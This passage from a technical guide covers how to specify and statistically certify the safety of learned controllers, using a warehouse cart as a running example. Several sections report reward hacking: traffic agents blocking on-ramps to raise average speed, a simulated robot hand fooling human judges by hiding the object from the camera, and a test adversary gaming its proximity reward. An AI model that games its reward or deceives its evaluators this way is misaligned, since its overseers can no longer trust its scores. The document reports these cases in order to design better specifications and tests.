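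The third formula needs its last clause, "or it stays at rest throughout", which is easy to overlook. Under the standard definition, which *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives in full, "until" holds only if the second event occurs. Without the clause, if the supervisor goes home without resetting the cart, the log violates the formula even though the cart never moved.

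Ordinary sentences can be ambiguous too. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) uses a requirement for a car's automatic transmission that, whenever the speed is above 50, "the rpm should be below 3000 in three time units". This could mean that the rpm must be below 3000 at some moment within the three units, throughout them, or exactly at the end. Each reading has a different formula, and the same log can satisfy one and violate another. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a language-model tool that asks the user to clarify a requirement before translating it.

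A true-or-false verdict is the same for a miss of a centimetre and a miss of a metre. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, therefore proposed verdicts with more than two values. In STL, this verdict is a number called the robustness of the formula. For a condition x ≥ c, it is x − c. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in the interval and "eventually" the largest. The log satisfies the formula if the robustness is positive and violates it if the robustness is negative, and the absolute value is the margin. A robustness of zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes.

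For example, a cart on a dry floor that starts full braking at 2 m/s with 2.2 m left has a margin of 0.2 m in every reading, so the first formula has a robustness of 0.2 m. If the cart instead coasts for one step from a gap of 2.1 m before braking, the margin drops from 0.1 to −0.1 m and stays there, so the robustness is −0.1 m. In a real log, the permitted sensor errors can shift the margin by about 0.09 m at this speed, so a robustness of −0.1 m is only just enough to conclude that the cart violated the formula.

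Robustness can be misleading when a specification joins several conditions with "and", because the combined score is the lowest of the conditions' scores. In the deadline formula, the score for v ≤ 0.02 is at most 0.02 because speed is never negative. In any run where a person appears, a cart with 3 cm to spare therefore gets the same score as one with 3 m. Developers should rescale the conditions first or report them separately. The score also records only the worst moment, so one violation counts the same as fifty of the same size.

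### Formulas from a hazard analysis

An analyst who has finished STPA already has most of a specification, in the form of constraints on the agent. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2025), in *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis*, automate the step from unsafe control actions to formulas, with rules for six types of unsafe action. Let C be the dangerous context and A the command. If the command is unsafe in that context, the formula is

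G(C → ¬A),

or "whenever the context holds, the controller does not give the command". If the danger is that the command comes too late, it is

G(¬C → X(C → A)),

or "if the context is absent now and present at the next step, the command comes at that step". (A separate clause covers runs that start in the context.) For the cart, C is d < v²/(2b) + vΔt and A is full braking.

Writing the rules exposed an ambiguity in STPA. "The controller does not give the command" may mean that the command is missing at any one step, or that it never comes while the context lasts. There is no official interpretation, so two careful analysts could derive different formulas from the same table. Petzold and von Hanxleden chose the second meaning because STPA's other types of unsafe control action cover the first, and they disagree with most of the formulas in an earlier proposal.

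The same software generates the core of a controller from the formulas, and a controller built this way ran successfully as a cruise control on Lego robots. The software can't generate a trained network, but developers could use the formulas to check a network's logs or to build a shield. They would still have to supply the numbers. Even for the Lego robots, somebody had to add the safe-distance calculation by hand.

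If the hazards exist only as prose, a language model can draft the formulas. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes capturing the intended meaning as much harder than getting the syntax right. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a checker that finds counterexamples, which the model uses to correct its formulas. It reports that no final formula violated the given safety constraints. But if those constraints leave out grip, a formula that also leaves it out can pass the check.

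### Reward and failure condition

Training compares behaviours by their reward, so an agent can score higher by violating the failure condition that a certifier will use to judge it. If the developers track only the reward, this looks like an improvement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises developers to log real measures of the task separately from the reward.

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the forest drone with one reward and scored its obstacle-avoidance phase with a different formula, −5 × (required distance − actual distance) / required distance. With a required distance of 0.25 m, the score is −1 at 0.20 m and −5 at contact. After tests showed that the drone came too close to the tree, they added a penalty for this to the training reward.

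Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward but badly on what the designers wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examines a simulated case from traffic control, in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The designers want short commutes for everybody, but the reward is average speed. That seems reasonable, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic.

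Cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Measured by total commute time, this policy scored −57,380, about 25 times worse than the −2,280 scored by a policy that imitates human driving. A policy trained directly on commute time scored −930. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin led to a result about eight times worse than the baseline.

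Average speed was a good measure only in the situations where people had used it. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so nobody had seen the measure fail there. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty for visiting situations that are rare under the baseline policy. The best version of this penalty raised the traffic score to −1,150, which is better than the score from imitating human driving.

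They also point out that adding constraints only shifts the difficulty to specifying them. The same is true of failure conditions. "No car waits on a ramp for more than five minutes" would catch the blocked ramps, but someone has to think of ramps to write it. A failure condition is still easier to write than a reward, because it has to describe only what must not happen. Testers can also check a new condition against old logs, provided the logs contain the right variables.

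### Hazards that come late

Discounting can lead to a dangerous policy even when the reward includes a large penalty for every failure. With γ = 0.99, the value used for the drone, a penalty 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For the cart, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. Suppose a driving style earns 1 extra point now but overheats the brakes and makes the cart certain to hit the wall 100 seconds later. The penalty of 100 points then counts as only 0.004 points, so the agent gets a higher return by overheating the brakes.

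A penalty of more than about 23,000 points would reverse this. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves more generally that, for any chosen tolerance, a large enough penalty on the discounted risk makes the optimal policy safe up to that tolerance. However, training doesn't always find the optimal policy, and very large penalties tend to make training unstable. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight of the late penalty to 0.37, though learning usually becomes slower and noisier.

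Discounted safety scores have the same problem. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) shows that such a score equals the probability of staying safe until a random end time. With γ = 0.99, the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts about 100 steps on average, or 10 seconds on the cart. A policy certain to crash after 100 seconds would score 99.996%.

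Discounting can favour the riskier of two policies when the reward is for meeting the specification. In an example from *DeepLTL* (2024), one action always succeeds and another fails 1% of the time, but the second has the higher discounted return because its rewards come closer together. The paper's remedy is to discount only the successes, not the steps between them. For a frozen policy, a certifier can ask for the undiscounted probability of failure over the whole delivery.

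### An average is not a probability

The constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) to the reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, in which training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward subject to

E[C] ≤ κ, where C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H.

H is the number of steps in a run and κ is the limit. For the cart, c might be 0.1 s for each step in which the brakes are above their temperature limit, so C would be the total time they spend above it in one delivery.

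Suppose that under one policy, one delivery in 1,000 has 10 s of exposure, and under another, one delivery in 10 has 0.1 s. Both average 0.01 s per delivery, so both meet the limit κ = 0.01 s. But the second policy overheats the brakes 100 times as often, while the first may destroy them when they overheat.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a limit on average cost is not a guarantee for every run. It also promises safety "with probability at least 1−2δ". This is the probability, over the randomness of learning, that every policy chosen during training meets the limit on its *average* cost. It does not bound how often a run goes wrong.

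A tighter limit on the average can imply a limit on the probability. Any exposure lasts at least 0.1 s, so if the average is at most 0.0001 s per delivery, at most one delivery in 1,000 can have any exposure. But the policy with rare, long exposure would fail this limit on the average, even though it already meets the one-in-1,000 limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat the two kinds of constraint as related but not equivalent.

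Three other kinds of limit are common. A chance constraint, P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ, has two numbers, a budget d for the exposure and a permitted probability δ of exceeding it. An almost-sure constraint sets δ to zero. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst runs, for example the worst 1%. For a level α, it can be calculated as

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of [ z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / (1 − α) ].

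At α = 0.99, the worst 1% of deliveries under the first policy average 1 s, because 0.1% of all deliveries have 10 s and the other 0.9% have none. Under the second policy, each of the worst 1% has 0.1 s.

| Limit on exposure per delivery | One in 1,000 with 10 s | One in 10 with 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 0.01 s | Passes (0.01 s) | Passes (0.01 s) |
| None in at least 99% of deliveries | Passes (99.9%) | Fails (90%) |
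| Average of the worst 1% at most 0.5 s | Fails (1 s) | Passes (0.1 s) |
| None in any delivery | Fails | Fails |

The choice therefore depends on the harm. A chance constraint fits when any exposure at all is a failure, as with contact at full speed. It ignores how far a run exceeds the budget, so CVaR is better when the damage grows with exposure. The almost-sure constraint is the most attractive, but it is achievable only if every disturbance is bounded. If wind or sensor error can in principle take any value, there may be no policy that satisfies it. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found no general definition of risk in their survey, so a certifier who reads that an agent is "risk-aware" should ask which of these limits it was trained to meet.

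A less obvious drawback of chance constraints is that an optimal policy may choose an unsafe action because it has a lower cost, even when a safer one is available. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) show this in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. In their smallest example, one action has zero cost and is always unsafe. The other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the lowest-cost policy picks between the two actions at random with equal probability, although always choosing the second would raise the probability of safety to 50%.

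They also simulated a delivery robot that had to succeed 60% of the time. The standard policy occasionally gave up on a delivery to save energy. When the researchers counted only the cost of successful runs, the robot no longer gained from giving up, and the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7. The cart's agent can likewise save time by using its full permitted contact rate of one in 1,000, so the trained policy is unlikely to stay well below that rate.

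Training to a very small δ also takes many practice runs. Mestres and colleagues extended a training method to chance constraints and ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone. By their formula, each policy update needs at least 12 million practice runs to estimate the probability of failure to within 0.001 with 99% confidence. They acknowledge that their experiments don't meet all of the theory's assumptions.

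### Near misses and invisible hazards

A near miss needs its own predicate. Senczyszyn and colleagues had one, the 0.25 m separation, but left it out of the success rate. *Z-Merge* (2025), which trains cars to merge onto a highway, by contrast penalises an agent both for a collision and whenever its time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 1.2 s.

That threshold would be useless for the cart. A cart that correctly starts braking 2.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s has a time to collision of 1.1 s, so every good stop from full speed would count as a near miss. A threshold on the spare stopping distance, such as less than 0.1 m, separates good stops from bad ones. Testers should record near misses separately from contacts, because a fall in near misses could offset a rise in contacts in a single total.

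Other hazards, such as those on the wet floor, don't appear in the readings. After the run, a program can sometimes detect them by calculating b from the log. If the speed falls from 2.0 to 1.5 m/s during one second of full braking, b is 0.5 m/s², give or take 0.04 for sensor error, and the program can recompute the margin. If the cart never braked hard, the log contains no evidence about b, and the correct verdict is "unknown". A program that can return only "safe" or "unsafe" will probably count such runs as safe.

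Cameras and human judges can also be deceived. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to hold it. The experimenters solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to see. In tests of a real machine, an independent measurement, such as a force sensor in the wall, would serve the same purpose.

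Some conditions, such as "the load looks unstable", have no obvious measured variable. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies temporal logic to embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts an image. This allows more conditions to be stated, but the certifier also needs evidence that the embedding separates stable loads from unstable ones.

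### Conditions that are too strict or that conflict

Suppose the cart must always be able to stop before it reaches a person who steps out from between the shelves. If a person might appear 0.1 m ahead, the cart can go no faster than about 0.36 m/s, allowing for one lost time step. If a person might appear directly in front of it, the cart must not move at all. The specification therefore also needs a formula such as F₍₀,₆₀₀₎ delivered to rule out H-3, the delivery that never arrives. Petzold and von Hanxleden extend STPA with "desired control actions" for this reason. At 0.36 m/s the cart covers about 215 m in 600 seconds, so the two requirements contradict each other on any longer route.

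*A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents an automatic test of whether any signal could satisfy a specification. The test would find the contradiction on the long route only if the formulas also described how speed changes position. A condition can also be too easy to meet. Every log in which no person appears satisfies the deadline formula, so testers should also report how often the formula's trigger occurred.

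When requirements conflict, the developers can rank them. The method in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) minimizes violation of the most important rule first, and considers a lower-ranked rule only where this does not increase violation of the higher-ranked ones. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) looks for compromises in which no rule's violation can be reduced without increasing another's. There may be many such compromises, so someone has to choose among them.

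A strict ranking is easier to audit, but it can give absurd results near a threshold. Suppose a tall load tips over if the cart brakes harder than 0.5 m/s², and the cart is 0.97 m from the wall at 1 m/s. To avoid contact, it must brake at about 0.52 m/s², which tips the load. At 0.5 m/s², the load stays upright but the cart touches the wall at 0.17 m/s. If "no contact" ranks first, the cart must tip the load to avoid a light touch. If the owner and the certifier have agreed to tolerate contact below 0.2 m/s, the cart can brake at 0.5 m/s² and meet both conditions.

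## Risk: estimating how often a failure condition occurs

An owner might tolerate a weekly touch at 0.17 m/s, but not a weekly collision at 2 m/s. A statement of risk must therefore include both severity and frequency, with a unit for the frequency.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the right unit for measuring how often a machine fails depends on what the machine does. A rate per hour suits a controller that is always active. A probability per demand suits an emergency brake, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. A probability per mission suits work with a natural beginning and end. They suggest a rate per flight for flight controls, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing, however long the cruise lasts.

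The unit also affects how large a risk looks. For a cart that makes six deliveries an hour, one collision in 10,000 deliveries means 1.2 collisions in a working year of 2,000 hours.

### Targets in aviation and industry

For large airplanes, the FAA links each severity class to an average probability per flight hour.

| Severity of the failure condition | Allowed probability per flight hour | What this means in service |
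|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No limit | |
| Minor | About 10⁻³ or less | May happen one or more times in the life of each airplane |
| Major | About 10⁻⁵ or less | Not expected in the life of every airplane, but may happen several times across a number of them |
| Hazardous | About 10⁻⁷ or less | May happen a few times in the life of all airplanes of the type |
| Catastrophic | About 10⁻⁹ or less | Not expected in the life of all airplanes of the type |

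The older European guidance, JAR-25's *AMJ 25.1309*, explains the last figure. Its drafters wanted system failures of all kinds to cause at most one catastrophe in ten million flight hours. They assumed that an airplane has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one, and gave each an equal share of that limit. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would then have about a 10% chance of experiencing a given catastrophic failure condition in 30 years.

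The FAA generally considers a purely quantitative analysis insufficient for catastrophic conditions. Designers must also assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and show that the result isn't catastrophic. They usually do this with redundancy, which is hard to achieve with copies of a neural network.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, describes a hypothetical system that keeps an airplane on the runway's centre line after touchdown. It rates both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic. Three cameras each feed a separate unit with its own neural network. On simulated images, the chosen network had a mean squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in daytime conditions. If all three units run this network,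 darkness may cause errors in all three at once. The network was trained on labelled images, not by reinforcement learning, but copies of a reinforcement-learning policy would also share errors.

Industries outside aviation commonly use IEC 61508, a standard that grades safety functions, such as an automatic emergency stop, by safety integrity level (SIL). Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces the SIL targets from the 2010 edition. The middle column applies to functions needed at most once a year.

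| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, likewise accepts no claim below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and its guidance sets the limit at 10⁻⁶ per demand. It typically assumes that a human operator fails to respond correctly once in ten demands, and at best once in a hundred. A supervisor with a stop button therefore typically reduces the cart's risk by a factor of 10, and by a factor of 100 at most.

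The IEC's overview of the standard (2022) separates random hardware failures, from causes such as wear, from systematic failures, which have causes such as a wrong specification or a software error. It cites an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents, in which more than 60% of the failures were built in before the system entered service. When a policy brakes late, that is also a systematic failure, so developers have to estimate how often it happens by testing.

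### The rule of three

Suppose a failure has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n.

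For 20 runs without a failure, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%. The forest drone's perfect score without wind came from 20 runs, so it is compatible with a crash in about one flight in seven. At a wind speed of 4.5 m/s, one of 20 runs failed, and a similar calculation gives an upper bound of about 22%. These two results are too close to show that the wind made any difference.

The runs must also be independent and resemble service. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic and every run starts from the same state, 20 runs are one run repeated 20 times. Twenty deliveries on one dry afternoon add little more, because the conditions barely change between them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models such dependence, including the case where one failure makes the next more likely.

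The same rule works for hours. A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

### Two arguments from 1993

If software has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli concluded from figures like these in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

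Butler and Finelli also considered faster tests. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time drops to 16 days. But flight controls process ten or more inputs per second, and they expected a test to take at least as long as the real operation.

Simulation has made that part of their argument outdated. If one processor core simulates the cart 1,000 times faster than real time, 10,000 cores produce three billion simulated hours in 12.5 days, and a program checks the failure condition automatically. The remaining difficulty is whether an hour in the simulator is as good evidence of the failure rate as an hour in the warehouse.

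Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Even odds of a billion more hours require either a billion failure-free hours already observed or very strong prior reasons to trust the system.

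They doubt that the usual reasons are strong enough. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the next system an 11/12 probability of being sufficiently reliable. A mathematical proof covers a description of the system and its surroundings, and the real ones may differ from that description.

Successive repairs improve reliability less and less. In one reported test programme, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so those that remain are rare. A bad repair can also introduce a new fault. This risk is especially relevant to retraining, which may change thousands of weights to correct one mistake, so a developer shouldn't simply add the old policy's clean runs to the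 new policy's record.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at SIL 4, yet states elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### The reply from conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about an unknown failure rate, but they can't justify a full probability distribution for it. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of their beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the rate is below 10⁻³. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

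For the cart, suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the contact probability is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger value p. In the worst case, a good cart is only just good, with a contact probability of exactly ε, and a bad cart is only just worse than p, so that tests are least likely to expose it. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

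θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁴ and p = 10⁻³, about 830 clean runs are enough for 95% confidence, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who starts with θ = 0.5 needs about 3,270, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the number of runs.

This reply is useful for moderate targets, but it doesn't overturn the 1993 conclusion. With θ = 0.9, a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour and an ε of 10⁻¹⁰, the assessor still needs about 830 million failure-free hours. The assessor also needs evidence for the 90%, such as a verified action filter or a long record with very similar carts; a high score in training wouldn't justify it.

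Most early versions of the method assumed failure-free tests, which is unrealistic for learned systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends it to autonomous vehicles that sometimes fail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers records that don't show which kind of failure occurred. If a cart's log contains two impacts and nobody knows whether they were dangerous, the assessor calculates the confidence for zero, one and two dangerous impacts and uses the lowest. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability that the software will operate without failure in future, which an owner may find easier to use.

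### Dividing the claim between agent and filter

Engineers can also avoid billions of test hours by splitting the claim into two that they test separately. Suppose the agent creates a dangerous approach at most once in 100,000 hours, and a separate filter fails to prevent a collision at most once in 1,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, collisions occur at most 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ times per hour. By the rule of three, the agent needs 300,000 hours without a dangerous approach, which 100 carts can complete in 125 days, and the filter needs 3,000 demands without a failure.

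The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates, and Littlewood and Strigini explain why the assumption is often wrong. Some situations are harder than others, so a situation that makes one program fail is more likely to make a second fail, even if separate teams wrote them.

The wet floor is such a situation because it causes both the agent and a filter that uses the dry value of b to fail. If the cart meets a wet floor on a fast approach once every 100,000 hours, and both then fail, the collision rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the product. Developers could not have learned this from the filter's 3,000 successes on dry floors. Developers who use the multiplication need to look for shared causes, such as a common sensor or a common value of b, and estimate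 their frequency separately.

### Importance sampling

Plain Monte Carlo sampling simulates service conditions directly. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) gives the method's relative error as about 1/√(np) for an event of probability p in n runs. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million runs.

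Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. For example, suppose the cart can hit the wall only if its distance sensor drops out during an approach, which has a probability of 0.01, and its brakes are badly worn, which has a probability of 0.001. The developers do the following:

1. They choose new probabilities for the simulator, here 0.5 for each condition.
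2. They run 1,000 approaches. About 250 have both conditions, and suppose that 125 of those end in contact.
3. They give each contact a weight, its probability in service divided by its probability in the test. Here this is (0.01 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.00004.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of runs: 125 × 0.00004 / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The estimated contact probability is 5 in a million approaches, with a standard error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 29 million runs for the same precision. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) shows why direct sampling needs so many runs when a failure requires two conditions to occur together. If the first condition has probability δ and the second has probability ε given the first, it takes on the order of 1/(δε) runs on average to see one failure.

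The method estimates a true failure probability only if the weights are right and the new distribution covers every way to fail. Either assumption can be wrong without any sign in the results. The example multiplies 0.01 by 0.001, which assumes that the conditions are independent. If badly maintained carts have both worn brakes and unreliable sensors, so that half of the carts with worn brakes also lose the sensor reading, the contact probability is 50 times higher. If carts can also hit the wall in a third way that the test distribution never produces, the estimate leaves it out, however many runs the developers make.

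A policy that picks actions at random is another source of chance. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) handle this case by altering a model's weights so that it produces the rare outcome more often, then reweighting the results. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, in generative models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. A frozen policy that always takes its most probable action has no such randomness.

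Subset simulation breaks the rare event into steps. Suppose one approach in ten ends with less than 0.5 m to spare. The developers restart the simulation from those approaches and find that one in ten of the continuations ends with less than 0.3 m. Six such steps, each with a probability of 0.1, lead to an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and each step needs perhaps a thousand runs. The method assumes the developers can measure how close a run came to failure. *SCARCE* (2026) instead learns this measure from data, for language and vision models.

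### Adaptive stress testing and risk-guided search

These methods require a list of dangerous conditions or a measure of danger. When developers don't know what to look for, they can train a second agent, called an adversary, to make the controller fail.

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied to aircraft collision avoidance in 2015, searches for the most likely failure. At each time step, an adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error, and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. This reward is close to zero for ordinary disturbances and strongly negative for improbable ones. If the run ends without a failure, the adversary receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the system came close to failing. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary gets the highest total reward by causing a failure through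 the most probable sequence of disturbances.

Suppose the search can make the cart hit the wall with three sensor dropouts in a row, each with a probability of 0.01, or with one large distance error that has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The dropouts earn a total reward of 3 × ln 0.01 = −13.8 and the single error earns ln 10⁻⁴ = −9.2, so the search settles on the error. The developers now know one plausible accident and its probability in the model. If each disturbance has a definite probability, the probability of this accident is a lower bound on the total probability of failure, which may be much higher. A thousand other failure sequences with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each would together add 10⁻³, ten times the probability of the most likely one. The method also assumes that the disturbance probabilities are right and that the search didn't get stuck on a less likely failure.

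*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) describes risk-guided search, in which an adversary maximises a risk score, such as closeness to a moving robot, that does not include probability. The search can therefore find accidents that depend on behaviour that nobody could assign a probability to, such as a worker's path across the floor.

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tried this on a simulated factory robot with a conventional controller. The adversary steered a worker who could walk at up to 1.5 m/s, and it earned a high score when the worker collided with the moving robot. Each test run had up to 20,000 attempts. The better version of the adversary caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, and one of the collisions exposed a gap between the areas that the robot's laser scanners covered.

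The other version hacked its reward. It earned points at every step for being near the moving robot, so the worker stepped in front of it, waited for the emergency stop, stepped aside to let it restart, and repeated this until time ran out. Huck and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each attempt.

The adversary also tended to find the same accidents repeatedly. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into nine types by features such as speed and direction. When the worker and the robot started face to face and the scanners had a range of 1.25 m, the two adversaries and random walking each found only five types. The other four may be impossible in that setting, or all three methods may have missed them.

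A search of this kind assumes that the risk score leads towards real failures, and it doesn't estimate how often they occur. If the worker collides with the robot in a quarter of the attempts, that fraction isn't the collision rate in service, because the search chooses the worker's movements to cause collisions. A search that finds no failures doesn't support a bound on the rate either, because the rule of three requires runs drawn from service conditions. But developers can use the accidents it finds to choose the distribution for importance sampling, which does estimate the rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) takes this approach, first characterising the set of failures and then certifying a failure probability for a set of starting states.

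### Probabilistic model checking

Under a frozen policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. If the chain is small enough, a program can calculate the failure probability without sampling. The states of real systems are continuous, so developers first group them into a finite set.

For the cart, suppose the groups are "normal approach", "late braking", "contact" and "delivered". From a normal approach, the cart completes the delivery with a probability of 0.1, goes on to another normal approach with 0.899, and brakes late with 0.001. After late braking, it returns to normal with 0.98 and makes contact with 0.02. Let N and L be the probabilities of eventual contact from the normal and the late state. Then

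N = 0.899N + 0.001L and L = 0.98N + 0.02.

Solving the two equations gives N ≈ 0.0002, or one contact in 5,000 deliveries.

The answer is exact for this chain, but the chain's probabilities have to be estimated. If 200 simulated cases of late braking produced no contact, a developer might enter zero, and the chain would then give a zero probability of contact. The rule of three instead gives an upper bound of 0.015, which leads to one contact in about 6,700 deliveries. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate such probabilities, because developers of robots for dangerous sites have hardly any data on catastrophic failures.

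The chain also assumes that every case of late braking is alike, so it can hide differences between carts, just as an average over randomised brakes does. If the 0.02 comes entirely from the 2% of carts with weak brakes, which hit the wall whenever they brake late, those carts make contact in about one delivery in 100. Adding brake condition to the state would show this difference but make the chain larger. Huck describes the same trade-off for robots, where a more detailed simulation soon has too many possibilities to search exhaustively. He therefore analyses a coarse model completely, then uses a detailed simulation to check the dangerous sequences the coarse model produces.

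### Measured rates for learned controllers

Recent experiments with learned controllers provide little evidence that their failure rates are low enough to meet these targets. For example, the forest drone's bound of 14% per flight is far above the 0.1% per hour that the FAA allows for even a minor failure condition on an airplane.

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports a violation probability of zero in two simulated tasks, a walk across a grid with random deviations and a car that drives to a goal. Two earlier methods often violated the safety limits and reached the goal less often. The zero is plausible because the new method includes a shield, and in both models the probability of leaving the safe states is zero while the shield is active. However, the result depends on those models. The car task also doesn't satisfy one of the paper's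 theoretical assumptions, so success there is an experimental result. Without a proof, observing no violations in 1,000 sampled runs would support an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation probability.

These experiments compare training methods, and a difference between 55% and 95% is enough for that purpose. A certifier needs the absolute rate, along with the number of runs, their starting states and the exact failure condition.

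### How the simulator's error enters the estimate

A sceptic can object that every simulated rate is only as good as the environment model. The objection is correct, and one can calculate how much it matters. Let p̂ be the estimate from n simulated runs, p_sim the exact failure probability in the simulator, and p_real the probability in service. Then

|p̂ − p_real| ≤ |p̂ − p_sim| + |p_sim − p_real|.

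More runs reduce the first term but don't change the second, so developers with enough computing power can estimate the wrong quantity very precisely.

Part of the second term is numerical error, because a simulator approximates continuous motion in discrete time steps. *Higher-Order Approximation of Exit Functionals in Sampling-Based Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that, for a class of controllers that plan by sampling, this error in the failure probability is at most C·h^κ, where h is the step size and C and κ are constants. Smaller steps can therefore reduce the error as far as the available computing power allows.

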